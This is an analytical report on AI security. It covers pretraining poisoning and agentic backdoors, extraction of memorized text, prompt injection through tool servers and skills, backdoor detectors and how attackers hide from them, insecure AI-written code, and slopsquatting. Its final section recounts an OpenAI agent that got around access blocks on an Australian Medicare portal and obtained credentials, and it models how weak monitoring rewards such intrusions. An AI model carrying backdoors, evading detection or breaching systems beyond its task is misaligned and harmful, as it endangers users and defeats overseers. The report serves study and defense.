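To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do. Most of these attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, though this estimate ignores that many sites block automated posting.

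The figure of 250 documents, however, comes from Souly and colleagues, whose documents each held hundreds of tokens of gibberish. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words of ordinary prose, and it's quite possible that 250 of them would have no noticeable effect on a large model. The same analysis also ruled out automated advertising as a route, because the text that crawlers save never includes the advertisements' content.

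To test the effect of planted comments, Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two companies' names in otherwise identical sentences. Without poisoning, the largest model favored the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Further training on clean conversations removed most of the effect, leaving the largest model favoring the attacker's choice 54.0% of the time at the highest poisoning rate, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model.

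### Backdoors in agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor more dangerous than a slight preference for Boeing. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token set of web text, trained models on it, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, and the attacker could change that program at any time.

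The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the agent using the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. An attacker would not need to plant such a trigger, because the company's employees would type it themselves. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in text the agent had to read, the figure was only 10.5%. Counting any success in 32 tries overstates how reliably the attack works, since 92.7% could reflect a success rate as low as 8% per try. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5% against 58.3%), so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

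The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a technician's note that mentioned the file path and the command together. Fake conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could recognize by their format, were much less effective.

Larger models were easier to attack. The figure for the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Graf and colleagues, however, found that clean training removed more of the poison from larger models. The results may differ because a general preference between companies affects many ordinary sentences, so ordinary training can shift it back, while clean data almost never contains the situation that triggers a backdoor. Neither team trained a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

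Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, with the rare string as the trigger. At 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents of this kind, the figure was 20.0% in a single training run. With 2,500 documents, it fell to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a tenth as many documents, so the number an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on what the model has to learn. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to get 500,000 documents into a training set. The strong version of this attack is therefore out of reach for someone who only posts comments, though perhaps not for someone who controls a popular website or a large source of text.

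### What comes back out

Information can also leak from the training data to whoever uses the model. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it saw, and for some passages the easiest way to do this is to store them nearly word for word, which researchers call *memorization*. If the maker of the clinic's assistant had trained it on old patient emails, a stranger might be able to extract parts of them.

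Memorization is hard to measure because a good model can complete many sentences it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, accounted for this by comparing text from the training data with similar text written later. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. It did so for 0.74% of the passages it had trained on, but for only one of 5,000 newer ones. When they asked for only 10 tokens, the rate for training passages was 7.54%, but about a quarter of those matches would be expected even on unseen text. Studies that count short matches can therefore overstate memorization.

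A model can memorize little text on average but much of a particular work. Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, meaning it gave those passages higher probabilities than any passage in a newer book by the same author. Most of this text could not be extracted in practice, because only 12.3% of the book would appear reliably within 100,000 tries, and some of the rest would take longer than the age of the universe to generate.

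Commercial products also reproduce their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four 2025 models by giving them the opening of a book and asking for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and their output contained 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers worked around their safeguards. Most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. A famous novel is also close to a worst case, because the web has many copies and quotations of it, and models memorize repeated text more readily than text that appears once, such as a private email.

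Sometimes an attacker only wants to know whether a text was in the training data. If a model learned from the records of an addiction clinic, confirming that someone's record was among them would be damaging enough. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the best methods for this on models of up to a billion parameters. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would pick the right one less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing, which is not accurate enough to be sure about any one person.

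These problems also affect systems other than language models. Some databases now learn from past requests how to answer new ones faster. In *Learned Systems Security*, Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed that this speedup lets a user of such a database reliably tell, by timing a request, whether somebody has made it before. They also used specially chosen entries to make another learned component, the index that finds records, use so much memory that a machine with 16 gigabytes crashed within seconds.

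### Model files, tool servers and skills

Few companies train their own models, so most inherit whatever is in the ones they download. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes between tampering with a model's code and tampering with its weights. A model file can contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the file, and conventional malware scanners look for this. A backdoor in the weights is a pattern spread over a large table of numbers, with no malicious code for these scanners to detect.

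Agents need further components. A *tool server* is a program that offers functions an agent can call, such as looking up a free appointment. Many use a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. A *skill* is a set of written instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, defenders can log each call to a tool server and compare it with known actions. A skill, however, goes straight into the text the model reads, and what it does depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list all its possible effects in advance.

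Both give an attacker a convenient place to put a prompt injection, which the user then installs. The poisoning experiments described above took place on researchers' own models, but attackers are already using this route. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a scan of thousands of published skills, during which researchers watched malicious publishers at work. Some had encoded their instructions so that a person skimming the file would not notice them.

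Ox Security conducted a larger survey, examining 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Ox sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the size of the problem. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of the tool servers and 26% of the skills it flagged as suspicious. Code that runs on installation, the classic sign of a malicious package, appeared in 16% of the flagged tool servers and none of the flagged skills. A scanner that checks only for such code would therefore miss all the flagged skills.

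These percentages are shares of the items Ox flagged, not of everything it examined. If Ox had flagged 1% of 10,000 tool servers, 22% of those would be 22 servers, or about one in 450 overall. The survey is better evidence of what malicious components look like than of how common they are.

### What the defenses catch

A publisher can protect software with a digital signature by computing a short fingerprint of a file and signing it with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the file came from the holder of that key and has not changed since. *Provenance records* add a history of who built a component and from what. Together they can reveal that someone has swapped a model file on a download site, but not that the publisher was malicious from the start. Of the malicious tool servers in the Ox survey, 82% were already malicious in the first version that Ox saw, so there was no clean original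 to compare them with. An attacker could also register a package under a name that a language model had made up and give it a valid signature.

Signatures also work only when there is code to sign and check. Ox could identify an owner for the source code of 70% of tool servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large library of ordinary software. About two thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's own computers, so customers couldn't check which code was running or whether it had changed.

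Fingerprints help with training data as well. A dataset's makers can publish one for each web page, so that downloaders can discard any page that has changed since it was collected. This keeps out content added by someone who buys an expired domain, but it also removes pages that changed for innocent reasons. It doesn't catch a planted comment that was already on the page when the makers collected it. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments, treat pages with open comment forms as less trustworthy, or compare copies of a page over time and check new material from users more closely.

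Filters work well against text that looks strange. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite web text, which some developers do to improve its quality, removed gibberish and repeated commands, but about two thirds of planted claims about companies survived with their meaning intact. Poisoned documents can also be so rare that a filter discards far more clean ones. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a filter that wrongly rejected one clean document in a thousand would discard about a million clean documents. Even if it caught 99% of the poisoned ones, the attacker could compensate by posting 100 times as many.

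Developers can also test the finished model. Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize poisoned examples especially strongly. It gets a model to produce memorized text, then searches that text for phrases that act like triggers. It doesn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. On a site that hosts 10,000 models, one of them poisoned, even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms for one real find. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a commercial model that customers can use only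 over the internet.

Sampling a model's unprompted output is less effective at revealing a backdoor when the trigger is not a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 unprompted samples from the model was related to the backdoor.

Attackers who know how a model will be tested for backdoors can prepare for the test, as they do with filters for prompt injection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoored models by analyzing their weights, without running them. When an attacker adjusted the training to hide the traces, the method found it in 0 of 16 models, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

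A developer who finds a backdoor still has to remove it. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that this may mean retraining the model at considerable expense, and that the new version may perform worse on ordinary tasks. Some companies will prefer to keep the flawed model and restrict its use.

Hu and colleagues think limits on the agent are the more practical defense, since nobody can guarantee clean data. The agent has to issue a command whatever the trigger is, so the limits that work against prompt injection also work here, even if the defender doesn't know a backdoor exists. They would not help against a backdoor that only produces text, such as biased advice, or stop a poisoned coding agent from writing programs with subtle security flaws, since writing programs is its job. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could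 plant such a habit as durably as a single fixed command.

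## Security flaws in code written by AI

Coding models that nobody has poisoned still write insecure programs. Suppose the clinic wants a website where patients can book appointments, and its developer has a coding agent (an agent that reads and edits a project's files and runs its tests) write most of it. The finished website is an ordinary program with a database and contains no model. But if the agent left the booking form open to SQL injection, an attacker can exploit the flaw without knowing that an AI wrote the code, and the patients whose records leak may never have used a language model.

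### How often the code fails a security test

Veracode (2026), a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, regularly gives language models programming tasks in which a particular security flaw is possible, without mentioning security in the request. In October 2026, the 18 models it tested avoided the flaw 62% of the time on average, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did best, at 73%, and the weakest model scored 44%. Nearly all the code was syntactically valid, so a developer who only checked that it compiled would not notice the flaws.

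The results vary widely by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection 84% of the time and weak encryption 87% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which text submitted by one visitor to a website runs as a program in other people's browsers, only 18% of the time. They avoided log injection, in which an outsider's text forges entries in a program's records, 13% of the time. (These four rates average about 50%, so they probably cover more models than the 18 in the ranking.) Cross-site scripting accounted for most of the improvement since July. Veracode's explanation is that a model can fix cross-site scripting by recognizing a pattern, but has to follow data through several functions to avoid log injection.

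Veracode's 38% failure rate covers only security-sensitive tasks, so it does not measure how much AI-written code is insecure overall. Much ordinary code, such as a function that adds up an invoice, has no room for any of the four flaws. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Models would have passed about 85% of the time if Veracode had tested only SQL injection and encryption, and about 15% if it had tested only the other two flaws. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that generated code needs scanning.

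Some of the rise from 56% to 62% may come from the choice of models, since the July edition, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), covered 11 models and the October edition covered 18. But newer models seem to be better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best score in July, 68%, and OpenAI's newer model scored five points higher.

On larger jobs the results can be worse. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on tasks from real software projects and found exploitable flaws in over 70% of the solutions that worked. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI write a program without reading the code closely.)

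### Copying the flaws next door

Most programming takes place inside an existing project, where an agent reads the surrounding files and tries to match them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether agents also copy the security flaws they find there. They gave agents the same task in versions of a project that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

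In the first experiment, agents had to write a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming languages. The repository held up to five finished applications that the new one didn't depend on. In one version these applications had security flaws, in another the researchers had fixed the flaws, and in a third the repository held no other applications. The researchers checked that each new application worked, then attacked it, for example with SQL injections. An application counted as a success only if it passed every test.

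The second experiment used 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory-safety mistake, such as copying data without checking that it fits in the space reserved. The researchers removed the code at each place and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. In one version of the project, similar code elsewhere followed the secure pattern, and in the other version it didn't. They then built the program and ran it on an input known to crash the flawed original.

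| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Average difference in success rate | Individual agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 backend tasks | Insecure neighbors with no neighbors | 3.4 points lower | 2.1 to 4.5 points lower |
| 96 backend tasks | Secure neighbors with no neighbors | 4.4 points higher | 1.4 to 9.0 points higher |
| 96 backend tasks | Insecure neighbors with secure neighbors | 7.8 points lower | up to 12.5 points lower |
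| 20 pairs in C and C++ projects | Insecure similar code with secure similar code | 35.4 points lower | 25.0 to 49.0 points lower |

The averages of 3.4 and 35.4 points that Sun and colleagues highlight are not directly comparable. The 3.4-point figure compares insecure neighboring code with an empty repository. The 35.4-point figure comes from the C and C++ tasks, which have no empty-repository baseline because an agent filling a gap in a real project always has other code around it. It therefore compares the two extremes, and the comparable backend result is 7.8 points.

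Even so, the effect was much larger in the real C and C++ projects than in the backend tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that passed the crash test 91% of the time when similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was not. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when they need the surrounding code to do the job, as they did only in the C and C++ projects.

The 35.4 points probably overstate what happens in a typical project. The researchers selected places where programmers had already made mistakes and where similar code existed elsewhere. They rewrote that similar code to be consistently secure or consistently insecure, whereas real projects often mix the two. On the other hand, the crash test used only one known input per task, so some programs counted as secure may have had other flaws.

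The agents seem to have copied specific patterns instead of becoming generally careless, because neighbors' flaws made little difference when that kind of flaw couldn't occur in the new application. When the researchers told agents to follow the existing style, going from one related neighbor to five increased both the harm from insecure code and the benefit from secure code.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Asking agents to follow the project's conventions widened the gap in success rates between secure and insecure C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them to follow security practices, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones. The warning about copying bugs also made agents copy less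 of the good code.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review vulnerable C and C++ code that each had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In separate copies of the same conversations, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of answers the agents cited similar, equally flawed code elsewhere in the project. Models' explanations of their own behavior aren't always reliable, but these are consistent with the experiment, in which changing the other code changed the result.

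However, the agents rarely warned about flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. A follow-up request for a review would catch many of these flaws, but developers have to know to ask for one.

Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes an example for the next agent, so that the least careful contributor sets the standard for everyone. Secure code spreads the same way, so a well-kept project could also improve. The researchers tested only one step of this cycle, and they didn't give the tasks to human programmers, who also learn a project's habits by reading its code.

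### Packages that do not exist

A language model can also add a flaw to a program by naming packages that don't exist, an error researchers call *package hallucination*. Packages are ready-made code that developers download from public libraries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and most programs rely on them. When a model writes a program, it also names the packages to install, and some of those names are made up.

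When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and the developer looks for something else. But models tend to repeat the same invented names, and anybody with an email address can publish a package on npm or PyPI. If an attacker has published a malicious package under one of those names, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. This attack is called *slopsquatting*, and it doesn't require the attacker to contact the developer or tamper with the model.

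Spracklen and colleagues (2025) studied 576,000 pieces of code generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five newer models. The paper's fourth version, which corrects the earlier ones, reports rates from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, with the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%.

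The large gap between open and commercial models has therefore closed, at least among leading models. It is less clear whether commercial models have improved. Churilov removed several kinds of false alarm, especially cases where a program correctly refers to a real package by a slightly different name, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Spracklen and colleagues did not make all of these corrections, so better counting may explain the drop from 5.2%. The newer models may also have seen the questions in training.

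Package hallucination, in which a model invents package names, is still a concern in small open models. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that earlier methods could count modules that come with a programming language as inventions, which inflated the hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 points. Giving the models information from the package library reduced hallucinations in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. When the question contained made-up package names, the rate rose by as much as 45 points.

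The five models Churilov tested all invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. An attacker can't use all of these names, because four belong to a part of npm where only one organization can publish, and PyPI blocks some names.

Churilov checked 2,282 invented names after about six months and found that someone had registered 25 of them, or about 1%. The list of 104 shared names had been public by mistake for most of that time, but only one was registered, a rate no higher than for the unpublished names. The comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect from publishing the names.

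Most of the risk is still potential. The five models included an invented package in about 2.7% of their answers. If people register about 1.1% of the invented names, and are as likely to register rare names as common ones, roughly one answer in 3,400 would point to a package that someone has since published. Many of those packages may be harmless, because researchers and defenders reserve names too. Churilov didn't inspect most of them, but one had contained malware, which npm removed. At least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware before the tests.

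Checking that a package exists before installing it stops ordinary mistakes but not slopsquatting, because the attacker has already published the package. A developer also has to check who published it and whether it is the package the program needs.

### People write flaws too

One objection to these figures is that human programmers make the same mistakes. SQL injection flaws are older than language models, which learned them from code that people wrote. If a model's code is no worse than the code it replaces, using it doesn't make software less safe.

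Some early evidence supports the objection less than it seems to. Asare and colleagues took places where people had introduced vulnerabilities and had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, write the code instead. Copilot repeated the flaw only about a third of the time. But the study included only places where a person had introduced a flaw, and a second person would probably not have repeated every flaw either.

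*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares code written by people and by models for the same tasks. The study collected functions that people had written for public projects and had models write versions from the descriptions, producing 787,562 pairs. A scanner then checked both versions for risky patterns. The models' code had more security warnings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but in C it had fewer severe memory-safety warnings than the human code. The models' functions were also only about half as long, possibly because code from mature projects has had years to accumulate special cases.

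Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared the code that agents and people contributed to 182 public repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They ran a security scanner on the files before and after each change and adjusted for differences between projects. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of code as people did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. They also added slightly more outside packages with known flaws. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's.

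*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from December 2024 to July 2025. Among those it could analyze, 2.9% of the AI agents' pull requests contained a suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of the human ones. Agents left passwords and similar secrets in the code less than half as often as people did, which accounted for much of the difference. The rate varied widely among products, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were also far longer.

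The two results are partly compatible. Kraishan's 2.9% and 4.6% are the shares of pull requests with at least one pattern, and per line of code the study found almost no difference between agents and people. It matched fixed text patterns, a cruder method than Xia and Miller's scanner. Only 9,750 of its 33,596 agent pull requests came from the projects that supplied the human sample, so some of the gap may reflect different kinds of projects. Xia and Miller's study is more recent and better controlled, but it probably understates the difference because some of the "human" code will have come from AI tools that leave no trace. Neither study confirmed that the patterns it found were exploitable.

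Other studies also find small differences. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests led to bugs slightly less often than human ones, though the difference was mostly not statistically significant. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that how AI-generated code compares with human code on security depends on the programming language. Overall, agents seem somewhat worse than people per line of code in some settings and about equal in others. The evidence doesn't support claims that their code is many times more dangerous.

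Confirmed flaws are harder to attribute to AI. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026) searches public security advisories for flaws that AI-written code introduced. Between May 2025 and late March 2026, it found 78 among 46,831 advisories. According to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026), the monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

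These numbers are tiny, but the true ones must be higher, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix and AI-written code often carries no label. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports 850,157 changes by Claude Code in public repositories. Searching only for the tool's own account would have found 3.3% of them. The rise since January could come from more AI-written code, better detection, or both.

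### Whether anyone checks

One worry is that people check code less carefully when a machine has written it, and so release flaws they would otherwise have caught. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 students and professionals. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) adds that participants in the experiment who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts produced more secure code.

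Results from later experiments have been less clear. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 students and found that an AI assistant increased critical flaws by 10% at most. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot made code more secure on a complex problem and had no significant effect on a simpler one. The tools in all these experiments are now several generations old.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two tasks each, one to do with Copilot and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers that they would judge the code on security, but none of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

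Most developers didn't notice that their solutions were insecure. They acknowledged it in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the overconfidence existed without Copilot. Only two participants clearly raised security with Copilot on their own initiative. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but only 42% of the cases where the program failed to check that it had reached the right server.

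On the Gmail task, 10 of 22 developers produced a working program without Copilot and 20 of 22 with it, in less than half the time. A broken program never goes into use, so Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that someone could release, although it didn't make any one program less secure.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on observing and interviewing 15 software engineers, describes their trust in AI as poorly matched to how security-sensitive a task is. The sample is small, so the finding justifies further research but is weak evidence about developers in general.

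Many pull requests in public projects also get no review from another person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by humans in the same repositories, and found that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each. The agents' pull requests were more likely to get some review, but among pull requests that got one, people alone had reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans'. Other AI agents alone had reviewed 58% and 53%, and the rest had both kinds of reviewer. The lack of human review is therefore a general problem in these projects, and it matters more as the amount of code grows. Xia and Miller found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project accepted without review, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code. This is a correlation, and projects that skip reviews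 may be careless in other ways.

### More code at a lower rate

The number of flaws depends on how much code people produce as well as on how good it is:

flawed solutions = number of tasks × flaw rate

The average flaw rate in Veracode's tests of AI-written code fell from 44% to 38% between July and October 2026. At those rates, a company that doubled its use of AI from 1,000 such tasks to 2,000 would still see the number of flawed results rise from about 440 to 760.

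| Tasks | Flaw rate | Flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44% | 440 |
| 1,160 | 38% | about 440 |
| 2,000 | 38% | 760 |
| 2,000 | 27% (the best models) | 540 |

The company now has 320 more flawed solutions than before, even though its tools have improved. A rise in output of about 16% (44 ÷ 38 − 1) is enough to cancel out the improvement. With the best models, the company could increase its output by about 63% before it had more flawed solutions than at the start.

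These tasks are security-sensitive, so the totals don't apply to code in general. But the break-even point holds for any mix of work, as long as the mix stays the same and the flaw rate falls by the same proportion.

Output has probably grown by far more than 16%. Khosravani and Mockus counted about 75,000 changes a month from identifiable coding agents in December 2024 and 320,000 by the middle of 2025. Part of the increase came from better coverage of public repositories, and much of it may be code that people would otherwise have written themselves. Xia and Miller also cite a study of 807 projects that adopted Cursor, in which development sped up only temporarily but the increase in scanner warnings lasted.

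Security warnings can rise more when agents add to the total amount of code than when they only replace human code. Suppose a team used to write 100,000 lines a year by hand, with 100 security warnings. If agents wrote the same amount at Xia and Miller's rate, which is 14% higher, there would be 114. If the team instead wrote 50,000 lines by hand and its agents wrote another 150,000, the human code would have 50 warnings and the agents' code 171, for a total of 221. Of the 121 extra warnings, 100 would come from the additional code and 21 from the agents' higher rate. Even if the agents' rate were 14% lower than the human rate, the total would rise to 179.

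This partly answers the objection that people write flaws too. Even if AI writes code as well as people do, a project will have more flaws if it has more code. A team might accept 221 warnings in return for software that does twice as much, but its reviewers would have twice as many lines to read.

The calculation also leaves out repairs, including those people make with AI, and counts every flaw equally. A flaw in a script that only its author runs may never matter, but one in the clinic's booking site is more likely to matter because the site accepts text from anyone on the internet.

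## AI agents that exceed their task with no attacker involved

An AI agent can cause a security breach with no attacker, by pursuing an ordinary goal in a way that nobody authorized, whereas a flaw in the clinic's booking site does no damage until somebody attacks it. Nobody has hijacked the agent with planted text, and its user wants nothing improper. By September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their agents reached outside systems. One of these involved the Australian government, which later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, so outsiders can follow the events nearly day by day.

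### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance program, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up aggregate health care statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which models had to look up answers on the internet. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was experimental and lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products.

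Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on the parliamentary documents, places the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was still June 18 in the United States. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government research body, and then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal blocked some requests, the agent got around the access restrictions. It obtained internal files, login credentials and unpublished statistics, and left files of its own on the server.

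OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, said the portal contained no medical histories, individual claims or bank details. The harm was small mainly because Services Australia kept those records elsewhere. An agent that got around restrictions on a more sensitive system could have done much more damage.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare access at the time. OpenAI began searching the records of earlier runs in July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Its security team had documented the Medicare access by August 12. The company took another four weeks to tell anyone, attributing the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

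On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, 14 weeks after the access. Nobody knew about the access for roughly the first eight weeks, and only OpenAI knew for the next four.

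Early accounts made the incident look smaller than it was. The email of September 10 said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later account included them. At the first announcement Marles described the agents' dealings with three other agencies as "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Five days later Stanciuc summarized a different picture from OpenAI:

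| Agency | What OpenAI's models obtained | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Internal files, credentials, unpublished statistics | September 10 |
| Victorian Department of Health | Survey totals | September 10 |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | System settings and logs | September 18 |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Files that seem to have been public, though the agents also tried to bypass access controls | September 24 |

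OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend." In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized for the access and for its handling of it, and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident." Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The second remark is a reason for concern, since it means a model didn't need to do anything very clever to get into a government server.

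### How an error becomes a breach

The Medicare agent could have replied that the figure wasn't publicly available. Whether a model gives that answer depends partly on how developers score it in training. Suppose a task awards one point for the right number and nothing for any other answer. The model finds the number by permitted means 60% of the time. Something blocks it the other 40% of the time, and trying to get around the block works in 10% of those cases. A model that always stops at a block averages 0.60 points. One that always tries to get around it averages 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64, so training favors the second model even though nobody intended to reward break-ins.

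Developers can subtract points for unauthorized attempts, but only for those they detect. At a block, the model now expects:

average gain = chance that the attempt works − (chance of detection × penalty)

If monitoring catches 5% of attempts, stopping becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds two points (0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2). If it catches half of them, a penalty above 0.2 is enough. Weak monitoring therefore lets intrusions go unnoticed and also teaches the model that intrusions are rewarded. This explanation of the Medicare case is plausible but unproven. The agent may equally have failed to recognize that the portal's refusals were meant to keep it out.

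An agent can try many alternatives in the time a person takes to consider whether to continue. When OpenAI's agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, it was late morning on a working day at the company's California headquarters, yet OpenAI didn't find out for weeks. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, who concluded that other organizations should assume they can't see such behavior either unless they monitor their agents as they run.

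The number of runs makes intrusions by agents harder to catch. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If only one run in ten million led to an intrusion, a billion runs would produce 100. No staff could read a billion records, so software has to pick out the ones that need attention. To prevent an intrusion, it has to do so while the agent is still running.

### Permissions that the task did not need

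An agent that exceeds its task can do little harm if it lacks the necessary access. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Restrictions take work to set up, so companies under pressure to deploy early have a reason to delay them.

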